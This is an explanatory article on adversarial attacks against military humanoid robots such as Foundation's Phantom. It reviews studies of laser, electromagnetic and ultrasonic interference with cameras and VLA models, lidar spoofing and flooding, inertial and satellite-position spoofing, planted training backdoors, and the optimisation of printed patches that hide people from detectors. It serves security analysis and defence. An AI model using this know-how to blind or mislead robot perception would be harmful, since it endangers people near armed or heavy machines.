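# Adversarial attacks on military humanoid robots and the defences against them

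## Military humanoid robots, how they sense and decide, and what an adversarial attack is

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. A military humanoid is one that an armed force uses or tests for work that soldiers now do, such as carrying supplies, scouting buildings, breaching doors and perhaps, later, fighting. Engineers train the robot's neural networks on examples or in simulation to do things like recognise a person or keep balance on rubble, rather than writing out rules for each task. The resulting behaviour is usually good but occasionally very wrong. An adversarial attack is an enemy's attempt to make the software fail by giving it an input chosen for that purpose, such as a pattern on a wall, a false sensor reading or a well-timed shove. Such attacks became widely known through work on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014.

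### Military humanoids in late 2026

No army appears to have put a humanoid robot, armed or unarmed, into regular service yet. Phantom, made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company that started in 2024, has come closest. The first version, the MK-1, stands about 1.75 metres tall, weighs about 80 kilograms and moves at up to 1.7 metres per second. In *March of the Machines*, a story for TIME, Campbell (2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16. Hiru News lists the company's intended tasks as supply, reconnaissance, hazard inspection and the recovery of equipment or casualties, with "frontline weaponisation" as a further aim. Campbell also reports a planned trial with the US Marine Corps in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors.

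Two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February 2026, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), which reprints the TIME story with some additions. Their tasks there are less certain. The TIME text mentions support for frontline reconnaissance. Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that robots in the Ukrainian pilots moved objects (the story also ran as Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*). In The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*, he says the trials showed that the MK-1 can deliver cargo and help with evacuation.

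The accounts also disagree about weapons. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* cites Pathak as saying that the American pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them, while weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine. This seems to conflict with Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, where Pathak expects tests of weaponised versions to begin "as early as next year". InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), a Ukrainian report from November, describes the trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The account of unarmed trials seems more likely, but almost all of this information comes from a single executive. The Public notes that Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment and that the Pentagon did not reply. Foundation says that a human keeps the final decision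 on force, though InternetUA adds that the company does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

The trials seem to have exposed real weaknesses. InternetUA lists short battery life and poor protection against water and dust, and says that field work requires stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. A Phantom also crashed to the floor more than once outside Ukraine, during TIME's visit to the company's own premises. HigherGov's *Safe Falling and Failing For Humanoid Robots* (2026) reproduces a US Air Force call for research on the same problem, issued in June. Foundation has since presented a second version, the MK-2, with weatherproofing and a load capacity of 91 kilograms, and plans early production for the start of 2027.

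Even simple figures for Phantom vary by source. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* and The Public list the MK-1's load as 44 pounds (20 kilograms), while Hindustan Times lists it as 40 kilograms.

Foundation's government funding is even less clear. Campbell wrote in March of research contracts "worth a combined $24 million" with the Army, Navy and Air Force, including a Phase 3 award under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the federal programme that funds research at small firms. A month later Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented the same sum as one contract that the company had recently won, and a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026) repeated that version. When WIRED then asked for details, Foundation described two contracts it had inherited by buying Boardwalk Robotics and three that came through the Institute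 for Human and Machine Cognition, a research institute in Florida. WIRED found no sign of new government money that Foundation had secured independently.

The individually traceable Boardwalk awards are small. inknowvation's *SupplyBot*, a copy of a federal record, shows $111,359 from the Army for work on a humanoid resupply robot from 2020 to 2021. The official record for *Handler*, a project on grasping objects, shows $156,499 from NASA, a civilian agency. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* reports an inherited Air Force award of about $1.8 million. Together these make up less than a tenth of the $24 million headline figure, which is probably the total of several research agreements, at least some of which predate Foundation's ownership, and not an order for robots.

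Production has also fallen far behind announced targets. Koetsier, in *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, reports a target of up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027. Pathak told the Wall Street Journal that the company had deployed around ten and could build 300 to 500 a year, and he called earlier goals "pretty ambitious". Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, cites a CNBC report that the company missed its payroll on 30 October.

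There is less information about military humanoids in other countries. The TIME text names Russia and China as developers of humanoid soldiers but describes no specific machine. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, suggests that Ukraine may have approved combat humanoids, but expects cost to favour simpler wheeled machines, which are already used in combat. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the capture of a position by ground robots a milestone, but predicts that such robots will matter most in support of infantry for the foreseeable future.

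Specialists disagree widely about when humanoids will be ready. Colby Adcock, who runs the military software firm Scout AI, told TIME that combat use was "probably a couple years out". An anonymous roboticist who knows Foundation told WIRED it was surprising not to see such robots in the field already. Rodney Brooks, professor emeritus at MIT, expects reliable operation in complex, unfamiliar settings to take more than a decade. WIRED lists perception, navigation in new places and manipulation by hand as unsolved problems. These problems affect security as well as timing because they largely involve learned components, and an enemy can more easily cause a component to fail if it already makes mistakes in unfamiliar buildings.

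### From a camera reading to a footstep

Little about Phantom's software is public. VPK.name's *США отправили на Украину партию человекоподобных боевых роботов*, a Russian repost and a weak source, describes a vision system that relies mainly on cameras but also uses lidar-type sensors. The description below therefore covers the arrangement common to current humanoids, and the rates it gives are typical of those robots rather than measured on Phantom.

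| Stage | What it produces | Typical updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A grid of colour values | 30–60 |
| Depth sensor | A distance for each point in a short-range image | 30–90 |
| Lidar | A cloud of points from reflected laser pulses | 10–20 |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rate of rotation | 200–1,000 |
| Joint encoders | The angle of every joint | 1,000 or more |
| State estimator | Position, tilt and speed of the body | 200–1,000 |
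| Recognition network | Labels, locations and confidence scores | 10–30 |
| Planner or VLA model | A route, a walking command or a batch of movements | 1–10 |
| Walking policy | Target angles for the joints | 50–100 |
| Motor control | Torque at each joint | 1,000 or more |

Suppose the robot is walking down a corridor towards a man standing in a doorway. The camera records a frame of 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 921,600 numbers in all. The depth sensor and the lidar measure the distance to the man and the door frame. The inertial unit measures how the body is tipping and accelerating, and the encoders measure how far each joint has bent.

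The state estimator combines these readings into a single estimate of the robot's position, tilt and speed, because each is unreliable on its own. A speed calculated by adding up accelerations drifts from the true value within seconds. The estimator corrects this drift by using the changing joint angles of the planted leg to work out how fast the body is passing over the foot, but the correction is wrong if the foot slips.

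The camera frame goes to the recognition network, which returns a box around the man, a label such as "person" and a confidence score. The detection counts only if the score passes a threshold. The planner then combines the label with the map and issues a command, such as to slow down and bear left. Some newer robots replace recognition and planning with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction ("take the box to the door") and outputs robot movements. VLA models are slow, so many output a short batch of movements at each pass, which the robot then carries out.

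The walking policy sits below that. A policy is a learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions, and a walking policy needs few observations. A robot with 20 motors, about the number in a humanoid according to TIME, might supply its policy with 20 joint angles, 20 joint speeds, the 20 previous outputs, and three numbers each for tilt, rotation and the commanded velocity. That is 69 inputs, compared with nearly a million for the camera frame. The policy returns 20 target angles. For each joint, motor control then applies a torque proportional to the gap between the target and measured angles, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's speed.

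In a basic design, no lower stage of this chain checks the stage above it, so if the recognition network misses the man, the walking policy will walk the robot into him. Many walking policies take no camera input, so a misleading image cannot unbalance the robot directly, although it can steer it off a ledge. To make such a robot fall without a ledge, an attacker has to alter the ground, push the robot or interfere with its motion sensors.

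The stages that interpret the scene are also the slowest. At Phantom's quoted speed of 1.7 metres per second, the robot moves about 3 centimetres between outputs of a walking policy that runs 50 times a second, and 34 centimetres between decisions of a VLA model that runs five times a second. If a false reading lasts for a few decisions, the robot moves a full stride or more in that time.

### What counts as an adversarial example

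An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong output. The mathematical form states what the most effective alteration would be. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the original input, *y* for the correct output and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct one. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise *L*( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

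The perturbation bound ε (epsilon) is the assumed limit on how much the attacker can change an input. The bars denote the size of that change, often measured as the largest change to any single number in the input. For images, researchers often allow changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, about 3 per cent, which people rarely notice. An attacker who wants one specific mistake, such as a soldier labelled as a tree, instead minimises the loss measured against that chosen answer. A policy outputs a movement rather than a label, so the loss can measure how far the robot's action is from the right one.

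In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, gave the standard explanation of why a change of 3 per cent or less could matter. In a very simple model that illustrates it, a detector multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "person" and a negative one means "background". Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and a frame with a man in it scores, say, 0.6.

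The attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. He lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the robot no longer detects the man in the corridor.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out. The typical net shift is 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, which is 0.01, so the score stays between about 0.57 and 0.63 in nearly every trial. The deliberate change shifts the score 100 times as much, and this ratio grows as the square root of the number of inputs. A robot's ability to cope with dust, glare and sensor noise therefore does not show that it can withstand a deliberate attack.

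Over a small enough range of inputs, a deep network often behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each input) in place of the weights. Attackers usually take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

The same arithmetic suggests that a walking policy should be harder to upset in this particular way. If the overall strength of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1 in the example) stays the same but is spread over 69 inputs instead of 10,000, the worst shift within the same bound drops from 1 to about 0.08. But a walking policy acts 50 times a second and each of its outputs affects its next inputs, so small errors can build on one another, which can't happen with a single photograph.

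The formula describes an attacker who can edit numbers inside the computer. On a battlefield, an enemy can usually change only the robot's physical surroundings, and the change has to work despite distance, viewing angle, weather and camera noise. Physical attacks therefore often do not try to be invisible. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to part of the scene, that misleads a vision model. The attacker can alter the area inside the patch by any amount, so the attack is limited by the patch's size and position instead of a small ε.

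### What a wartime attacker knows and can reach

Any claim that a robot is vulnerable or safe depends on a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can access and wants to achieve. An attacker can disrupt a resupply run by making the robot stop or fall over, which many different errors can cause. Making the robot mistake one particular person for another requires much more control.

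Any enemy who holds the ground first can alter the robot's surroundings. Foundation's proposed missions make this easy because they send the robot to doors, bunkers and buildings that defenders have had time to prepare. The defenders can place objects, markings, lights and obstacles there without knowing anything about the robot's software.

An attacker can learn much more from a captured robot. According to the TIME text, sensitive data has already been taken from captured drones, and a humanoid that cannot get up after a fall is vulnerable to capture. Unless its storage is strongly encrypted, whoever recovers it may be able to copy its neural networks, which would expose every other robot that runs the same version. Stealing data and seizing control of a robot are ordinary security breaches, not adversarial attacks, but they can supply the knowledge that an adversarial attack needs.

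An enemy might not need to capture a military humanoid if it can obtain a commercial version of the same robot. Foundation leases its Phantom robots for $100,000 a year, and TIME reports that they are being tested in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore. Other humanoids are sold openly, including the Chinese-made Unitree G1, in which researchers have found security flaws. An attacker can rehearse on a commercial version, though the military one may well run different software.

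Many vision networks and several VLA models are free to download, including their weights, the internal numbers set by training. Robot makers commonly start from such a model and adapt it. It is unclear whether Phantom's control system, Cortex II, is built on one.

An attacker with access to the supply chain could tamper with training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. InternetUA reports the company's claim that Cortex II can learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations. If so, three corrupted demonstrations would be 5 per cent of the training data for that task. The harm they could do would depend on how the company checks its data and what the system had already learned.

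These kinds of access determine which methods the attacker can use. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters, which the attacker may have from a captured robot or published weights. The attacker can compute the gradient directly, which shows which way to push each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and, in the basic form, submits inputs and compares the outputs to work out the useful directions. In the linear example, someone who could read only the score would need about 10,000 trials, one for each input, to learn the sign of every weight. More efficient searches need fewer trials, but usually still hundreds or thousands. On a twin in a laboratory, these take an afternoon of computing. Against a robot on patrol they are infeasible, because each trial requires an encounter with the robot and the enemy can see its actions but not its score.

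This is why transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model, matters so much in war. It happens because networks trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features. Suppose, in the linear example, that the attacker has a substitute detector whose weights have the same sign as the real detector's on 75 per cent of the inputs. Then 7,500 pushes go the right way and 2,500 go the wrong way, so the score moves by 0.5 instead of 1. The man's score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the detector still finds him. At 85 per cent agreement the score moves by 0.7 and the detector misses him. If agreement is no better than chance, the attack does not move the score on average. A military developer can therefore gain some protection by moving away from public models and civilian versions, but how much is uncertain, since nobody outside the enemy's laboratory knows how closely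 the substitute matches the real detector.

As of late 2026, there is no public record of an adversarial attack on a fielded humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety, because very few humanoids have been near a front line, most public information about them comes from the company that makes them, and a robot tripped by an enemy looks much like one that tripped by itself. There is almost no direct evidence about military humanoids, so the case for worry rests on attacks that researchers have carried out on four-legged robots, robot arms, road vehicles and simulated bodies.

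## Interference with cameras, lidar, motion sensors and the data they send

An enemy can corrupt a robot's measurements before any neural network processes them by sending light, sound or radio energy into a sensor. This requires no access to the robot's software, and the enemy can switch the signal off after a few seconds, which leaves less evidence than a pattern painted on a wall. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents built on large pretrained networks, traces 29 of the 58 attacks it records to what the sensors take in. The share involving interference is smaller, because the 29 include printed patches and altered objects, which a working camera would record accurately.

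### Cameras and microphones

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel, up to a maximum. A laser shone into the lens can push large parts of the frame to that maximum, hiding the scene behind the glare. Weaker light has subtler effects. Many cameras read out their image one row at a time, so a laser that flickers during the read-out leaves coloured bands across the picture. A projector can lay a false image over the scene.

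Three other methods use no light. Electromagnetic interference with the connection that carries the image can make the receiver drop rows, which leaves purple stripes. Interference can also corrupt the record of where each frame is stored, so that parts of different frames are joined together. Ultrasound can shake the small motion sensor that some cameras use to steady their picture. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened, which blurs the image.

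In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried all six methods as black-box attacks on four VLA models. They simulated each attack, then carried it out on a real Franka Panda robot arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table shows the share of tasks completed by π0, the model that best withstood the camera attacks on the real arm, and the total for all four models.

| Interference | π0 in simulation, strongest setting | π0 on the real arm | All four models on the real arm |
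|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 33 of 40 |
| Laser glare | 53% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| Projected image | 91% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| Laser colour bands | 76% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 93% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 40 |
| Electromagnetic frame damage | 76% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 61% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 40 |

Under attack, the arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically. A projected image barely affected π0 in simulation but ruined nine of its ten real attempts, which is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' description of the simulated and physical results as strongly aligned. The models had been adapted to the real arm with only an hour of demonstrations, which may have left them brittle, or the simulated interference may have been too mild. Either way, a good score against simulated interference seems to be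 weak evidence of safety. Ten attempts per attack is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail all ten about once in 20 tests.

All these attacks have practical limits. A laser or projector needs a clear line to the lens or the scene, and the attacker has to keep it aimed, which is much harder against a humanoid whose head moves as it walks than against a robot arm at a workbench. Electromagnetic interference and ultrasound weaken quickly with distance. Shielding also reduces electromagnetic interference, and ultrasound works only on cameras with a stabiliser. However, an attacker who knows which doorway a robot is heading for can place the device there and let the robot walk towards it.

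An ordinary lamp may be enough to stop a camera-guided robot from completing its tasks. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied an attacker who sets up one coloured spotlight and can't adjust it afterwards. In simulation, a robot arm run by the VLA model SmolVLA completed between 58 and 89 per cent of tasks in normal light, depending on which of three sets the tasks came from. The most harmful spotlight they found cut this to zero in 500 attempts on each set. Spotlights with randomly chosen settings cut it to between 8 and 22 per cent.

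The random result probably matters more on a battlefield, because it suggests that an enemy who has never tested attacks on the robot could still do most of the damage. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that current VLA models cope badly with any unfamiliar lighting, so an attacker hardly needs a clever method. The model in this test had trained without varied lighting, shadows or reflections. A military robot trained outdoors should do better, though nobody has published a figure for one.

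If a robot takes spoken orders, an attacker can target its microphones with ultrasound, which people cannot hear, to drown out a command or add a false one. On the real arm in *Phantom Menace*, the four models completed 10 of 40 tasks when noise covered the instruction and 21 of 40 when the attacker added a false one. OpenVLA-OFT, which has an extra component that makes it follow instructions more closely, completed none of its ten tasks under false commands, while π0 completed nine.

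### Depth cameras

Depth cameras measure the distance to nearby surfaces. Many project a pattern of infrared dots and compare its image through two lenses, while others time the return of infrared light. Strong infrared light from another source can wash out the dots and leave holes in the depth image. If that light appears different through each lens, the camera may match the wrong points and miscalculate the distance to a surface. Direct sunlight causes some of the same errors, so manufacturers already try to limit them. An attacker would need to be fairly close and have a line of sight to the lenses or to the surface in front of them.

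There is little direct evidence on how interference with a depth camera affects a robot's behaviour. The arm in *Phantom Menace* carried Intel RealSense depth cameras, but the models used only the colour images. This gap is significant because humanoids that use vision to place their feet often rely on depth cameras.

### Lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance, so a forged pulse that arrives 20 nanoseconds before the true echo makes a wall look 3 metres closer. With enough forged pulses, an attacker can make the lidar detect objects that don't exist or miss real ones.

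Adding a convincing object is harder, since the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire in each direction. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and could draw chosen shapes on only one, an old model called the Velodyne VLP-16. On that model they drew shapes including a car and a person, with more than 6,000 false points. Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses, mainly to avoid interfering with one another, and this makes the prediction fail. Much of the earlier research had assumed full control over the false shape without showing it on any sensor other than the VLP-16.

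Making objects vanish requires less knowledge. The attacker fires pulses at the lidar at a much higher rate than the lidar's own, and it records these instead of the true echoes. Points that belonged to a person then appear at random distances, so the recognition software no longer detects the person. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a study of lidar attacks on vehicle positioning, the best such method removes almost all points across 80 degrees of the view.

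Until recently, tests of such attacks had reached at most 15 metres and 5 kilometres per hour, according to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). They hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a real car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour, starting when the car was about 110 metres from the attacking device. At the top speed, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the pedestrian, and every time at 30 to 70 metres. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 40 metres. In a slower test, a self-driving vehicle that normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car drove into it when attacked. The same vehicle stopped for a wall that wasn't there, although this attack relied on an older lidar with predictable timing.

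The Livox Horizon lidar on the fast car was a recent model but had no protection against foreign pulses. Some other recent lidars send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes with the wrong gap. In stationary tests of two such sensors, an improved attack still removed at least 96 per cent of the points in a narrow part of the view. The results on the moving car are less clear. With one of the protected sensors, a Hesai AT128, the attack at 60 kilometres per hour succeeded 50 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres, but the software missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time at that distance without an attack. At 40 to 50 metres, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, while the software missed the pedestrian 30 per cent of the time without one. The attack had a large effect at longer distances and no visible effect close up. These figures come from four runs at each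 speed.

The Livox Mid-360, a compact lidar suited to small robots, also checks its pulses, but Sato and colleagues found the check so simple that ordinary flooding gets past it.

A lidar also reveals its position, because it must keep emitting infrared light. In the car tests, the attacking device used this light to aim. The aim must still be precise, because an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at a range of 100 metres. The tests assumed a flat road and a lidar at a known, fixed height. Neither assumption holds for a humanoid on rubble or stairs, and inside a building walls block most long lines of sight. But a humanoid is also slower than a car. Phantom moves at 1.7 metres per second and needs 41 seconds to cover the 70 metres that the car covered in about four, so the attacker has much longer to find it and correct his aim.

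Electromagnetic interference needs less precision but works at shorter range. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested it on five commercial lidars. The interference could hide an object from 5 metres away without careful aim, add more than 16,000 false points to the VLP-16's data, or switch off two of the models.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how easily a robot could recognise a flooded lidar. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones and the result as nearly random noise. Sato and colleagues expect the random pattern to be easy to detect. Both are probably right in part, because a single false point looks like a real one, but scattered points where a corridor's walls should be are easy to notice. Even if the robot could tell that its lidar had become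 useless, it could still have no way to recover what was in front of it.

### False positions

Robots also use lidar to work out where they are. The software shifts each new scan until its walls and corners line up with the map or with earlier scans. If false points outweigh the real ones, the best fit is in the wrong place, and the software calculates that the robot has moved when it hasn't. *SLAMSpoof* used false points in this way against three common positioning methods for road vehicles.

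Surroundings with many distinctive corners and objects usually keep the lidar scan correctly aligned. A plain corridor gives less protection because its side walls look much the same along their length. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work even in feature-rich cities and indoor spaces by moving the false points over time. They also report that position estimates from inertial sensors expose the deception and limit the resulting drift, but this defence works only if the attacker has not also corrupted the inertial readings.

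Outdoors, a robot may also use satellite positioning. The receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can override them with imitations. The receiver then gives a position that looks precise and plausible but is wrong. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2022), a review of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, calls this kind of deception more mature than the others.

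An attacker who fakes satellite navigation signals has to match the true ones closely, or the reported position jumps and reveals the attack. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. Satellite signals barely reach the inside of buildings, where Foundation proposes to send its robots. A position error of 20 metres could take a humanoid to the wrong building, but it will not make the robot lose its balance.

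### Motion sensors and balance

An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation from the movement of tiny masses on springs. Sound at the natural frequency of one of these masses makes it vibrate, and the unit registers movement that isn't happening. The false reading may look like rapid shaking. It can also look like slow, steady rotation, because the unit samples the vibration only at intervals, much as a film can make a spinning wheel appear to turn slowly. The false rotation is more dangerous because it resembles real movement.

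To disturb a motion sensor with sound, an attacker needs loud sound matched to that particular sensor, and distance, casing and padding all weaken it. In 2015, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, made a small drone crash by disturbing its gyroscope with sound from a speaker close to the sensor. The ultrasonic attack in *Phantom Menace* disturbed an inertial unit that steadied a camera, so it spoiled the picture but did not affect balance. *SoK* predicts several attacks on robotic vehicles through false inertial readings. No public experiment appears to have made a humanoid fall with sound, and the range at which this might work is unknown.

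The possibility still matters because a biped depends on its tilt estimate far more than a wheeled vehicle does. A four-wheeled robot with its wheels 60 centimetres apart and its centre of mass 30 centimetres above the ground stays upright until it physically tips by 45 degrees, even if its tilt estimate is wrong. A humanoid of Phantom's size might have its centre of mass 90 centimetres up and, for part of every step, stand on one foot 10 centimetres wide. A sideways lean of just over 3 degrees would put its centre of mass beyond the edge of that foot.

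If the state estimator is wrong by that amount, the controller will tilt the body while trying to hold it vertical. Once a fall is under way, the overhang doubles about every fifth of a second, so a walking policy that runs 50 times a second makes about ten decisions per doubling. A quick step to the side could still save the robot, but a policy that receives a reading of "upright" is unlikely to take one. Walking policies tolerate some error because they usually train with noisy readings. Joint encoder readings can also indicate that something is wrong, if the policy has learned to use them.

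A false ground map is also a bigger problem for a walking robot than for a wheeled one. A wheel usually rolls over a 5-centimetre error in the map. A walking robot has to choose where to put its foot and start shifting its weight before the foot touches the ground. If the surface is 5 centimetres lower than the map shows, the foot lands late, when the body is already moving onto it. If an attacker has flooded the lidar with light and hidden the edge of a staircase, the planner may treat the gap as floor.

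Stopping is also less useful to a biped than to a car. After the car tests, Sato and colleagues suggested slowing down as a simple response to a flooded lidar. A stopped wheeled vehicle stands safely even with its computer switched off, but a standing humanoid must keep balancing with the same inertial sensors it used for walking. It can sit or lie down in a controlled way if it has been trained to. Otherwise the robot, which weighs about 80 kilograms, may fall on someone nearby.

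### Tampering with readings inside the robot

An intruder who controls the robot's computer can change sensor data after it has been measured, so the attack doesn't depend on distance, aim or line of sight. The mathematical definition of an adversarial example assumes this kind of direct access to the input. Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, describe how corrupted camera or lidar data leads to recognition errors and then to errors in navigation and planning. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, add that attackers can exploit the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint positions. It is difficult to interfere with a joint encoder from outside using a lamp or a laser, so these readings are exposed mainly to someone who already has access to the robot's systems.

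Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies for *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, and organised 39 known attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from the physical body to interaction with people. About a third of the studies concern the messaging software that passes data between a robot's programs, usually the Robot Operating System (ROS) and the data service beneath it. This layer matters most for forged readings. If the messages lack authentication, an intruder on the robot's internal network can intercept sensor data, change it and pass it on, or send movement commands. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici describe this exposure as theoretical for Unitree's humanoids, and they found no major documented cyberattack on any humanoid.

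Surve and colleagues also scored three robots, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit, with results from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent. The score is based on a comparison of each robot's defences with the list of known attacks, so it is closer to an audit of precautions than a measure of how often break-ins succeed. Only a few of the 89 studies followed an attack from one layer into another, so it is uncertain how far a forged reading would get in a complete humanoid before something rejected it.

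Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, objects that such frameworks try to organise knowledge that barely exists yet. He took apart a Unitree G1, copied its software and watched its network traffic. His criticism seems fair, although his own evidence is also limited, since it comes from one robot. His main findings vary a good deal in what an attacker could gain from them.

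The G1 encrypts its configuration files in two layers, but it uses fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files can decrypt them without the robot. This reveals how the robot's software is set up, which may help an intruder plan an attack but doesn't let them alter sensor readings or commands.

The robot also sends audio, images, spatial data and the state of its motors to outside servers without asking the user. Anyone who runs or breaks into those servers can read the sensor data, which on a battlefield could reveal where the robot is, what it sees and who is near it. However, reading the data does not let them change what the robot senses.

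Mayoral-Vilches ran an automated hacking program on the G1 and used it to map the manufacturer's cloud systems and prepare an attack on them. This shows that a humanoid can run hostile software, which is necessary for tampering from within. But he had the robot in his laboratory, and the program targeted the cloud, not the robot's own sensors or legs.

None of the three findings involves a forged sensor reading or movement command. An attacker would more likely forge these through the internal messages or the online software updates, since a malicious update could replace the programs that process sensor data. Phantom has different software from the G1, so flaws in the G1 don't imply the same flaws in Phantom.

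The leaks could still contribute to later attacks. Recorded images paired with motor data show how a robot responds to what its cameras detect, and an enemy with enough of this data could train a substitute model and test attacks on it. Those attacks would then be more likely to work on the real robot, even if the enemy had never copied its software.

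## Objects and markings that deceive recognition software

An enemy can deceive a robot by hanging a printed pattern on a wall or wearing it as a jacket. The camera records the pattern accurately, but the recognition network misinterprets it. The network has learned from examples which edges, colours and textures tend to appear where there is a person or a vehicle, and it has no separate definition of a person to check them against. A pattern that imitates or disrupts enough of these features can outweigh the evidence of a head, arms and legs, so the network can miss a person whom a human would spot at once in the same picture.

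Many detectors score thousands of overlapping boxes for each class of object before they return a box and a label. An attacker who changes these scores can make the robot miss a real object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel a real one, depending on which scores change.

### Missed, invented and mislabelled objects

An attacker may want a robot to miss soldiers, vehicles or mines. A robot that fails to detect a gunman in a doorway may walk past him or report that the room is empty. The attacker has to lower the confidence score of every candidate box that covers the man, since the robot will still detect him if one box scores above the detection threshold.

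To make the software report an object that isn't there, an enemy needs to push only one candidate box's confidence score above the detection threshold. They could use this to stop the robot, make it take a longer route, or trigger so many false alarms that its operators start to ignore them.

A robot that mislabels an object still registers that something is there. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated centre, Alhajjar (2022) gives the examples of an explosive device labelled as a rock and friendly vehicles labelled as hostile, which could lead to friendly fire. Whether a wrong label hides the target depends on what the robot is doing. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to evade drones and counted it as a success if the detector labelled the wearer as anything other than a person. That makes sense against a drone that searches for people,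 but a walking robot that avoids every obstacle would still go round the wearer.

Operators can catch a false alarm or a wrong label more easily than a miss, because a miss puts nothing on the screen for them to check. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2020, recommends keeping people involved because these attacks rarely fool them, but he accepts that this fails where software sifts more data than people can look at. Someone watching one robot's video would probably notice a man in a strange jacket, but someone supervising ten robots and waiting for alerts probably would not.

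### How an attacker finds a pattern

A pattern that works in one photograph often fails when the camera moves. Attackers can't know where the robot will stand, so they optimise the pattern against many simulated views. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from many angles.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use a formula for hiding vehicles that, with the averaging written out, looks like this:

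minimise over *P*: average over *x* and *t* of *S*( *A*(*P*, *x*, *t*) ) + α *N*(*P*) + β *V*(*P*)

*P* is the pattern, the only thing the attacker can change. Each *x* is an ordinary picture of the target, and each *t* is a random choice of conditions such as viewing direction, distance and brightness. *A*(*P*, *x*, *t*) is the picture with the pattern inserted as it would look under those conditions. *S* is the highest score the detector gives to any box on the target, so the attacker has to lower the scores of all the boxes to reduce it. *N* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. *V* penalises sharp differences between neighbouring dots, because printing and distance blur fine detail. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts.

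The attacker starts with a random pattern and improves it in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of the detector or of a substitute model, with new pictures and conditions. To make the detector report an object that isn't there, the attacker instead raises the score of an empty place. To cause a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces *S* with the loss for that label.

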